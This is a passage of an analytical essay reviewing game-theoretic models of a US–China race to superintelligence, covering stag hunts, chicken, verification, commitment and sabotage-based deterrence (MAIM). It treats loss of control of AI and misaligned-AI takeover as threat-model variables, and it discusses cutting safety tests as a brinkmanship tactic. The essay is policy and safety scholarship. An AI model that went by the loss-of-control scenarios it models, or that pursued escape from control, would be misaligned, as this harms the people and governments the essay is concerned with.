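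| Chance that the winner loses control (D = 9W) | Critical belief if L = −W | If L = −3W | If L = −9W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 15% | 63% | 77% | 89% |
| 20% | 44% | 62% | 80% |
| 30% | 26% | 41% | 64% |
| 50% | 11% | 20% | 38% |

In the last column, a state considers defeat by its rival as bad as doom, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example. The same paper quotes the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought doom was worse. When he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A government that agreed with him would put D far above the cost of losing and need much less assurance.

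The critical belief falls when a greater danger of doom widens the gap between mutual pausing and mutual racing, but it rises when a greater fear of losing widens the gap. In the example above, a greater fear of losing widened the gap from 1.8W to 2.6W and raised the critical belief from 44 to 62 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's claim that the critical belief falls as the gap widens therefore holds in the first case but not the second. Their assumption of a decisive military advantage makes doom more likely, which lowers the critical belief, but it also makes losing worse, which raises it.

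### Racing in a stag hunt

A race might still go ahead. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first, so each has an incentive to launch an unfinished system. In a stag hunt, that fear is enough to make both race, even if neither prefers winning alone to a mutual pause.

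A government may also be unsure which game its rival is playing. Suppose A thinks that p is 15 per cent and that L = −3W, so it needs to be 77 per cent sure that B will pause. A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B puts the danger at only 5 per cent, which would put B in a prisoner's dilemma and lead it to race. A can then be at most 70 per cent sure that B will pause, so it races. B may share A's view of the danger and be willing to pause, but if it understands A's doubts, it will race as well.

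A rational state will still race if it expects its rival to. To trust an agreement not to race, it therefore needs to know what its rival expects and how its rival values the outcomes, as well as whether its rival reasons correctly. Katzke and Futerman are too optimistic when they suggest that two states could trust an agreement once each had shown the other that it was rational, on the grounds that neither would then have a reason to break it.

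Monitoring helps because it lets a state respond to what its rival does instead of guessing what its rival believes. Suppose inspectors or satellites catch half of all breaches early enough for the other state to join the race on equal terms. In those cases both states get P, instead of S for the one that paused and T for the one that cheated. With the payoffs used here, this halves the critical belief, from 62 to 31 per cent when p is 20 per cent and L = −3W. Imperfect verification can therefore make a large difference, as Katzke and Futerman claim, if it gives warning in time.

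Katzke and Futerman expect that states could monitor one another's superintelligence projects. With present methods, such a project would need enormous data centres that other states could see from outside, and whistleblowers, auditors and devices built into chips could add further evidence. The main obstacle, which they take from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), is that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. This problem is greatest for a technology that is common throughout the economy and looks the same in military and civilian use. Katzke and Futerman concede that this describes AI in general and rules out a treaty covering all of it, but they think a project to build superintelligence would be distinguishable from ordinary AI.

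That separation is doubtful. If laboratories reach superintelligence by improving the general-purpose systems they already sell, inspectors will have no obvious way to tell when a commercial product becomes a forbidden project. Katzke and Futerman themselves add that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required.

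### Whether winning is worth what racers expect

Katzke and Futerman grant that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question that as well. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma, which they take to be how people who favour racing see the situation, and change one payoff at a time.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S |
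|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous than racers admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| A lone racer may not gain a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual restraint brings further benefits | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first change rests on the variety of dangers. On this view, they include takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of AI that obeys its owners, preventive war, a cascade of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the first danger. The others require laws, agreements and institutional changes, which take more time than a race allows.

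Racing also weakens alignment research. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to study and can use them to help with the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails them.

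Even so, a lower payoff for mutual racing leaves the states in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state still does better by racing if its rival pauses. The second change, to the value of racing alone, therefore matters more. The authors doubt that each step in AI capability would let its owner dominate a rival one step behind. A state might need to be many steps ahead, and such a lead would be hard to build because a follower can train its models on the leader's outputs or steal the leader's systems. The authors put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level protects against the most determined state attackers. A rival that still fell behind could turn to sabotage or missile strikes.

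Aschenbrenner would answer that automated AI research could make even a short lead decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen, but reply that such rapid progress also makes a loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its systems has no advantage to use. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument. Together, the two papers imply that supporters of racing cannot assume both a large prize and a smaller danger, because the sudden progress that would make the prize large would also increase the danger. Gradual progress might reduce the danger, but it would also reduce the prize. A government could still prefer to race in either case if the prize were large enough relative to the danger.

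At the third stage T and R are equal, and the authors say racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But it remains the safer choice, because it does as well as pausing against a rival that pauses and better against one that races. Only the last change, which raises R from 3 to 5, makes the game a stag hunt. The authors justify the increase by citing the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war, and the extra time that a mutual threat of sabotage might provide. Some of these benefits would come only from an agreement that worked well, so they are weaker evidence for a higher R when states that distrust each other merely pause. The authors also warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

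They do not say whether a state should race if its rival is certain to race whatever the state does. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because racing gives the rival a reason to race too, and holding back makes a race less likely. They add in a footnote that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's decisive advantage, which would count further against racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the harm from losing control the key variable in its model, and finds conditions under which a moratorium is in a state's own interest.

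## The view that each state would hold back on its own

A state in a stag hunt pauses only if it expects its rival to pause too. Some writers think fear of losing control could lead a state to pause whatever its rival does. An AI system that nobody can control endangers the country that builds it along with every other country, so a government that believed in the danger would not want to build one. It would need evidence about the technology to hold back, but not a treaty.

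### Restraint without an agreement

Katja Grace argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that if AI is dangerous enough to be a bad bet for whoever builds it, good information could achieve much of what people expect from international agreements. She gives the example of eating sand, which almost nobody does even though no treaty forbids it, because it is in almost nobody's interest and people know this. She grants that irrational people and people with unusual values would still be a problem.

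Countries also hold back from technologies that might benefit them. Grace's examples include human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. She thinks both could make a country more competitive, yet hardly anyone pursues them, and she knows of no explicit coordination between countries to avoid them. These cases are a weaker guide to AI, because a cloning programme would take a generation to bring any benefit and military leaders do not expect to lose a war because a rival has one.

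In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. But one person reasons that Bob might sprint, and that he himself could sprint more carefully than Bob. Sprinting is foolish if the sprinter's weight may break the ice. The analogy also shows the main difficulty for this view, which is that people who stand still can fall in if Bob runs.

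Governments and companies are racing, but Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns against inferring that racing is good for them. In her analogy, cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, though the horses may be full of enemy soldiers. She objects when people conclude from the race that winning justifies serious harm to others, or that there is no point in trying to persuade other racers to stop.

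*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the philosophy group Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, makes a similar point by contrasting superintelligence with weapons. A missile or a nuclear warhead mainly harms the adversary, and endangers its owner only through the adversary's response. An uncontrolled superintelligence can harm its owner directly. The paper likens the race to rushing to deploy a device of unknown yield "in a laboratory you cannot evacuate".

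The MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes a policy based on this argument in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and calls the contest a suicide race because both sides lose if either finishes. Countries already set safety standards for drugs, aircraft and food in their own interest, and their regulators exchange information afterwards. Tegmark wants each country to regulate AI the same way. Companies could sell any system that met the standards, but AGI would have to wait, like an unapproved drug, until its makers could show that they controlled it. Once the United States and China had each done this, they would have reason to press other countries to follow.

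The comparison with drugs is only partly helpful. A country that bans a dangerous drug protects its own patients even if its neighbour sells it, but a ban on AGI protects a country only from its own companies, not from its neighbour's. One reader made this objection to Tegmark, replying that the winning move is agreement, which is different from refusing to play.

### How much danger it would take

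Grace shows with a small numerical example how danger changes the game. Two players each own ten units of wealth. Building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds while the other does not takes everything the other owns. This is a prisoner's dilemma. She then adds a chance that any building at all, by either player, destroys everything that both own. If d is that chance, the expected payoffs are

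T = 9 − 20d

R = 0

P = −1 − 10d

S = −10

Grace herself works out the cases where the chance of doom is 0, 50 and 100 per cent. The columns for 20 and 95 per cent are calculated from her assumptions.

| Outcome for one player | d = 20% | d = 50% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it builds, the rival does not | 5 | −1 | −10 |
| R: neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P: both build | −3 | −6 | −10.5 |
| S: it does not build, the rival does | −10 | −10 | −10 |
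| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

With these numbers, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of doom reaches 45 per cent, and becomes harmony at 90 per cent. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up, and that human extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI.

The second threshold is so high because, as in the RAND model, a second builder adds nothing to the danger. A player that holds back while its rival builds loses all ten units, whether it is conquered or destroyed. Building too gives it some chance of keeping its wealth, so it holds back only when that chance is no longer worth the one-unit cost. If building were free, the game would remain a stag hunt until doom was certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's decision.

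To pause while a rival races, then, a state needs some reason to think that its own restraint makes it safer. Grace offers one in a second model, where one side's safety research also helps the other. In her example, an AI system that nobody has aligned has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of locking the world into a mediocre state. The rival puts all its effort into speed and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. A state that puts all its effort into safety gives up any chance of being first, but half the benefit of its work reaches the rival. Its best choice is still to work only on safety, because a fairly safe victory for the rival is better than winning unsafely itself.

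Grace says these models probably aren't very good, and that she uses them to show how much the answer depends on the details. This model requires the racing laboratory to adopt what its competitor learns about safety, and the friends she argues with doubt that it would.

### A model of caution between unequal states

Edward Roussel and colleagues give another reason for pausing alone in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been through peer review. In their model, a state that pauses may still win. Two states choose once between racing and pausing, and one of them then builds superintelligence. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control. If the winner paused, its system is certain to be safe. The authors call the pause a moratorium, but in their formulas it is a slower and perfectly safe way to finish. Four quantities describe the contest:

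- Δ (delta), the capability gap, which measures how far the leader is ahead of the laggard and is zero if they are equal;
- W, the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1: a safe win pays 1 and a safe loss pays 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1;
- C, the cost to each state of a loss of control, on the same scale;
- σ (sigma), uncertainty, which determines how closely the result follows from capability and speed.

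If both states make the same move, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the states are equal. A state improves its odds by racing while its rival pauses. Between equal states, the racer wins 82 per cent of the time if σ is 0.1 and 68 per cent if σ is 0.2.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the first, it pauses if its rival pauses:

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−g)) × q − 1

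Above the second, it pauses even if its rival races:

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^g − 1) × q − 1

Here g, the boost from racing, is 0.15 / σ, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same move. q is smaller for the leader than for the laggard, so the leader's thresholds are lower. The following values are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Situation | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
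|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader, gap 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any C from 0 up | 1.4 |
| Laggard, gap 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

In the first row, a state must fear a loss of control much more to pause alone than to pause along with its rival. When one of two equal states pauses while the other races, the racer will probably win, so the chance of a catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 per cent. But the pauser's chance of winning falls from 50 to 18 per cent.

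### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four worlds by which pairs of moves are stable. Three of these worlds appear when the states are equal. The payoffs below are for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Outcome for one state | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| R: both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P: both race | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |
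| S: it pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| World | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |

In the Preemption world, both states race, and if they are equal, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the Trust world, the game is a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. The fourth world, Subversion, arises only between unequal states, when the leader pauses and the laggard races. The game of chicken never arises, because a second state joining the race does not raise the danger above 15 per cent.

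The middle column matches a case from the earlier debate, in which Papenhausen assumed that losing is as bad as winning is good and that doom is nine times as bad as losing. The drop from losing to doom is then four times the drop from winning to losing, so C is 4. With σ at 0.1, the states are in a stag hunt, and each should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 31 per cent likely to pause. With σ at 0.2, they are in harmony, and neither needs assurance that the other will pause.

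Much therefore depends on σ, which nobody has measured. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but its formulas assume that somebody always builds superintelligence. In practice, σ represents how much luck affects who wins. When luck matters more, racing does less to improve a state's chance of winning, so the state gives up less by pausing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) reaches a compatible result with a different model, finding that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a large gain in the chance of victory.

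The 15 per cent figure is just as doubtful. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Those researchers were judging the danger of advanced AI in general, but the figure in the model should measure only the extra danger of racing instead of pausing. In the model, pausing carries no danger.

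The model also assumes that racing more recklessly means racing faster, because the same 15 per cent figure sets both the danger and the boost. Doubling that figure would raise the threshold for pausing alone between equal states from 8.9 to about 21, while doubling only the danger would lower it to about 3.1. So in this model, evidence that AI is more dangerous than governments believe favours caution only if the extra danger does not come with extra speed.

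### When the leader pauses and the laggard does not

Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and σ is 0.1, so that it wins 88 per cent of the time if both states make the same move. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the leader does. At C = 2, the laggard's chance of winning is 38 per cent, up from 12 per cent if both paused, and its payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21. The leader's payoff falls from 0.88 to 0.51, but it still pauses because racing too would reduce its payoff to 0.45.

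In this example, the leader's caution still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 15 per cent, if both raced, to a little under 6 per cent. But the laggard gains from that caution, and more evidence of danger will make it stop only if that evidence raises C above 3.6.

Above that point both states pause, although the laggard would still race if the leader did. So two states can reach a mutual pause without a treaty even if only one of them would pause unconditionally, as long as the other prefers to pause in reply and knows that the first will pause. Once the gap exceeds about 0.13, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, Trust disappears from the model. The leader then pauses at a lower C than the C at which the laggard would follow, so they never get stuck in a race that both would give up if they could trust each other.

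*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that learn over time and can either deploy a technology now or wait until they understand its risks. A laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable and highly hostile laggard cuts corners. Hostility also makes a laggard readier to race in Roussel and colleagues' model, but there falling further behind does too. With W = 1, the laggard gets nothing from a safe loss, and its racing brings danger only in the unlikely event that it wins.

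These numbers probably make the leader's position look stronger than it is. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state succeeds, which they list as a limitation of the model. If a careful leader won and the laggard went on to build its own unsafe system, the leader would have given up speed without escaping the danger.

How a state holds back also matters. In simulations from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that keeps its own risk below a monthly ceiling lowers the chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe but raises the chance of one worldwide. The ceiling slows the leader most when its systems are already very capable, which is when a racing follower can catch up. The paper assumes a particular path for the follower, so this is an example of what can go wrong, not an estimate of how likely it is.

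A leader that would pause without a treaty may still want one to stop the laggard. *The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side gains by keeping to the pact, so no outside authority has to enforce it.

### Caution for one country and caution for two

A state that acts only in its own interest also ignores its rival's losses. Suppose one of two states would gain 3 by racing, and each would lose 100 if AI escaped control. The first state will race if doing so adds less than 3 percentage points to the risk of escape. If the two states decided together, and the rival gained nothing from the race, they would accept less than 1.5 points. Counting third countries' losses would lower that limit further. If the racer's gain came entirely from its rival, the two states would accept no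 added risk.

The same gap appears in Roussel and colleagues' model. When C is 1 and the states are equal, a state that breaks a mutual pause gains 0.07 and its rival loses 0.44. The states' combined payoff is always higher if both pause, because a pause removes the danger and one of them still gets the prize. But each will race against a paused rival unless C is above 1.6.

A simple choice between racing and pausing leaves out part of this problem, because real governments can also choose how much to spend on safety and how long to wait. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a middle option in which a state continues development with more attention to safety. Two governments that paused on their own would each resume when the remaining danger to their own country seemed acceptable, which would be sooner than if they decided together. An agreement could therefore make a pause longer or stricter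 even in harmony, where each state would pause without one.

Better safety methods can also end a pause sooner. Stafford and colleagues find that when states are not using the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt states to use them. This can cancel out the improvement or even raise the total risk.

### What would persuade a government

The view assumes that evidence will change what governments do, but people with the same evidence can still choose differently. In a comment on Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Adam Kaufman writes that some people would happily accept a 50 per cent chance of death for a 50 per cent chance of aligned superintelligence, while others would refuse a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Another reader replies that most of the disagreement is factual, about how bad the future would be if another country built the technology first.

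Delay also has a downside. Logan Riggs estimates in the same discussion that about 1 per cent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them, and only people now alive count, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of doom by more than one percentage point. Roussel and colleagues' model does not include this loss, because a mutual pause delivers the full prize.

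National pride and fear of domination may also outweigh the danger. According to the Lowy Institute article, states see losing sovereignty as worse than mutual destruction, so the prospect of destruction no longer deters them. Such a government would have a C below zero. Roussel and colleagues leave out this possibility because they assume that a loss of control is at least as bad as a safe defeat.

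They argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising. They cite the open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause and gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a later statement on extinction risk signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a 2023 YouGov poll they also cite, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They also point to President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the safety institutes that several governments later founded.

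Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and a single poll measures concern at one time, so it can't show that concern is growing. Most of the evidence also covers the views of researchers and citizens, while the model depends on the views of those who decide for the state. A government can easily set up a safety institute and continue to race.

More recent signs from Washington suggest less restraint. The University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute reports that many in the national security elite think the AI arms race must be won, and that in January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance". A commentator at the National University of Singapore's Asia Research Institute is more hopeful, and suggests that rival states might quietly converge on containing extreme risks despite their hostile language.

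Even a real rise in fear would not by itself show that governments are moving towards a pause, because C measures the cost of losing control relative to the value of winning. If governments came to see both as twice as large, C would stay the same. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy moved from preventing the misuse of AI in general, in 2021 and 2022, to keeping China from reaching AGI first. That shift suggests that the perceived value of winning has grown too. The group at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to exceed the costs.

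Stronger evidence would come from a government restricting its own developers, at a real loss to itself, while believing that its rival was continuing development. Some AI companies paused parts of their training in 2026 without waiting for an agreement between states, but a company's reasons for stopping can differ from its government's.

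## The view that it is a game of chicken

A government may hold back reluctantly while its rival races. Such a government would rather race alone than join a mutual pause (T > R), but it would rather let its rival race alone than have both race (S > P). If both governments have these preferences, they are playing chicken.

AI might meet both conditions if a country could accept coming second but not two hurried projects at once. The winner would gain wealth and influence without being able to dominate the loser, which could buy or copy much of the technology later. Each project would also bring its own chance of disaster, so a second one would add to the danger. A government might then be willing to hurry if its rival held back, but not if its rival hurried too.

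### One project too many

Suppose that a loss of control would lower each state's payoff by 100, and that each racing project raises the chance of such a loss by 7 percentage points. Each project then lowers every state's payoff by 7 on average, whoever runs it. Suppose also that AI is worth 8 to a state that races alone and 6 to each of two states that race together. A lone racer gets 8 − 7 = 1, a state that yields to it gets −7, and two racers get 6 − 14 = −8 each.

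| Chicken with AI | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| A races | 1, −7 | −8, −8 |

The game has two equilibria in which one state yields and a third in which both choose at random. If B races with probability q, A's expected payoff is 1 − 9q from racing and −7q from pausing. These are equal when q is one half, so in the third equilibrium each state races half the time, and both race at once a quarter of the time. Each state's expected payoff is then −3.5, although a mutual pause would give it 0.

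The example works only within a narrow range of danger:

| Outcome for one state | Each project adds 5 points | 7 points | 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival pauses | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| R: both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P: both race | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| S: it pauses, the rival races | −5 | −7 | −9 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Harmony |

With these gains, the game is chicken only if each project adds between 6 and 8 points. If it adds less, a second racer still gains more than it risks, and if it adds more, even a lone racer loses. What a state loses by coming second matters as much. If a state that yielded also lost 2 because its rival had become more powerful, a loss it could have avoided by racing, S would fall to −9, which is below P, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

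### Few writers make this case

Writers on AI often mention the game of chicken but seldom argue that the AI race is one. The fullest treatment is in *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a prize essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*. It describes two states that can develop AI together or separately. Joint development has a 90 per cent chance of producing beneficial AI and a 10 per cent chance of producing harmful AI, while a state working alone has an even chance of producing either. Beneficial AI has a payoff of 10, which the partners split equally, and harmful AI has a payoff of -9 for each of them.

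If both states cooperate, each gets 4.5 − 0.9 = 3.6. If one also runs a secret project, it gains another 5 but loses another 4.5 to the added risk, so it gets 4.1. Its partner bears the same added risk without the gain and gets −0.9. If neither cooperates and each runs its own project, each gains 5 but loses 9 to the risk from the two projects, which leaves −4. The payoffs are ordered as in chicken, where a player does best by defecting alone and worst when both defect.

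The result depends on the generous assumption that the joint programme continues to benefit both partners after one has cheated. If the programme collapsed instead, the cheat would get 0.5 and its partner −4.5, and the game would be a stag hunt.

According to the essay, chicken will probably be rare. Its example is a moment when both states have built a superintelligence but not yet released it, and neither knows whether it will be safe. Since a technology takes years to develop, states usually have many chances to coordinate before such a moment. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a game of chicken can go on for some time. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the essay's own historical example, lasted almost two weeks.

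*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, follows the usual classification by treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken. The RAND model cannot produce chicken, because a second racer adds no danger in that model. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a second racer adds some danger, since a state that pauses might have won safely. But with the values they use, if losing control is bad enough to make a state yield to a racer, it is also bad enough to stop that state from racing against a paused rival.

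*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) raises another difficulty for this view. In its model, several players develop a risky technology for use in a contest with each other, and each decides how tightly to restrict it. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but also make the technology less powerful. In every equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of safety, even if some fear a catastrophe more than others do. Only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last. Unlike in chicken, therefore, one side's caution never balances the other's recklessness. States that can adjust their level of risk by degrees may behave more like these players than like two drivers who must either swerve or go straight.

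### Commitment and brinkmanship

If the states are playing chicken, each has reason to convince the other that it will not stop. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain strength by giving up its freedom to retreat. In the example above, if A binds itself to race and B sees this while it can still stop, B gets −7 by stopping or −8 by racing, so it stops. A then gets 1, instead of the −3.5 it could expect if both chose at random. A government might bind itself with a law against slowing down, long contracts for electricity and computing power, or a public promise to win, which its leader could not break without humiliation.

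The danger is that both states commit before either has seen the other's commitment, in which case they race together and get −8 each. If k is the chance that the rival commits at the same moment, a state that commits can expect 1 − 9k. A state that keeps its options open gets −7 if the rival has committed, and can expect −3.5 if the rival has not, because they then play the original game. Its average is therefore −3.5 − 3.5k, so committing is still the better choice unless k is above about 82 per cent.

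If both states randomise over whether to commit, each commits 82 per cent of the time. Both then race about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent when neither can commit. Each state's expected payoff is about −6.4 instead of −3.5, so both would be better off if neither could commit.

Committing not to back down is more dangerous in AI development than in a game of chicken on the road. A driver can see that the other has locked the steering wheel, but a government may not notice a rival's commitment or may think it is a bluff. A government that has made it hard to slow down will also find it hard to respond to warnings from its own laboratories.

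Schelling described a less drastic tactic, brinkmanship, in which a state deliberately creates a risk that it does not fully control and lets the risk grow until one side backs down. A government could do this by cutting safety tests each time its rival kept pace, in the hope that the rival would back down first. But neither government could tell which of their next systems would be the first that nobody can correct, whereas drivers playing chicken can judge the distance between their cars.

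### Threats to disable a rival's project

In this example, a state that races alone gains 1 and its rival loses 7, so the rival has a strong motive to interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a theory of deterrence on that motive, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that states can spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects fairly easily, so a state that seeks an AI monopoly and risks losing control must expect a rival to disable its project before it is complete. The rival could begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, launch military strikes.

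Hendrycks and his co-authors think that this already describes the relations between the major powers. It would require a shared understanding of the situation, but no long treaty negotiations. It could lead to a stalemate that postpones superintelligence and prevents many of the scenarios in which people lose control of AI.

The threat works only if the racer believes that its rival would carry it out. In the example, a paused state would save itself 7 by disabling the racer's project. If the attack carried a 5 per cent chance of a war that cost each side 100, it would be worth making only if its chance of success were above 71 per cent. A racer that expected such an attack would be risking a war for a gain of 1, so it would do better to pause. A credible threat therefore makes T lower than R, and the game is no longer chicken. A threat that the racer doubts may only start a second game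 of chicken, in which one government refuses to stop its project and the other refuses to let it continue.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, gives sabotage a less peaceful role. Root models the United States and China in a series of games, starting with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each state sabotages the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. The two states might then work together to prevent that spread.

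In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the fear of sabotage keeps states from racing, so little sabotage needs to happen. In Root's first game, states do sabotage each other, and fear of the technology may eventually lead them to cooperate. Root also finds that repeating the game makes matters worse, whereas in the model by Abraham and colleagues, repetition can sustain a pause. Repetition lets a state punish a breach, but it also gives two hostile states more occasions to harm each other.

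### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that MAIM deserves study but doubt that it could last. Improvements in algorithms and chips do not depend on a few large data centres, so sabotage would slow progress without stopping it. In time, developers might build AI more capable than today's best without large data centres, leaving no obvious target. They accept that even a temporary delay could be valuable, because it would give researchers and governments time to prepare.

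A long delay would probably need more than threats. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents a scenario, as a recommendation and not a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through decisive action. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right about algorithms and chips, a state relying on sabotage would have to find and disable smaller and smaller projects throughout those ten years.

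According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence also requires red lines that states can monitor and have clearly communicated, such as a ban on training a model beyond some level of skill in cyberattacks. States must be able and willing to act when a rival crosses one. Security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for rival governments to observe progress and interfere with it.

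That balance could easily fail. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that advanced AI may find and repair weaknesses in its developers' defences, and that cyberattacks have rarely had a large effect even in wars between capable states. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, only missile strikes would remain. A government might then fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there, and set off a nuclear exchange. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that a well-defended project would still be exposed to insiders, hackers and sabotage during its long construction, and that a rival could threaten other assets instead. But such threats would widen the conflict that deterrence is supposed to contain.

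The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring than the name MAIM implies. Papenhausen models a nuclear standoff in which each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, though with a weakened force. If both sides hold back, each gets 0. A side that strikes first loses 2, each side loses 4 if both strike, and a side that holds back under attack loses 5. This is a stag hunt, so each side strikes if it expects the other to. If sabotage is also easier for a state that has not yet been sabotaged, a government that expects an attack has reason to act first.

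Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if leaders already believe in it. A government that does not expect an attack will not hold back, and there may always be some leader who is unaware of the threat. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, gives a partial answer. Imminent superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone who was not developing it, whether or not it could also kill them. A rival therefore has a motive for sabotage even if it dismisses the danger of losing control, and a racer can recognise that motive without sharing the fear. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In chicken, restraint and assurance alone would not be enough, because a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would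 race.

### Telling chicken from a stag hunt

A state that is sure its rival will race slows down if the game is chicken, but races too if it is a stag hunt. A promise to pause therefore encourages the rival to race in chicken, whereas in a stag hunt it encourages the rival to pause as well.

Whether the game is chicken or a stag hunt depends partly on whether a government wants victory more than it fears defeat. Suppose that only one state can win, that two racers have equal chances, and that winning is worth 8. Racing instead of pausing then gains a state 8 if its rival pauses. If losing costs 2, racing against another racer gains 5, because it turns a certain loss of 2 into an average gain of 3. The states are in chicken if each project's added danger costs each of them between 5 and 8, because racing is then worthwhile only if the rival pauses. If losing costs 12, racing against another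 racer gains 10, and the states are in a stag hunt if the added danger costs each of them between 8 and 10. American officials speak more often of the danger of losing than of the rewards of winning, which counts against chicken.

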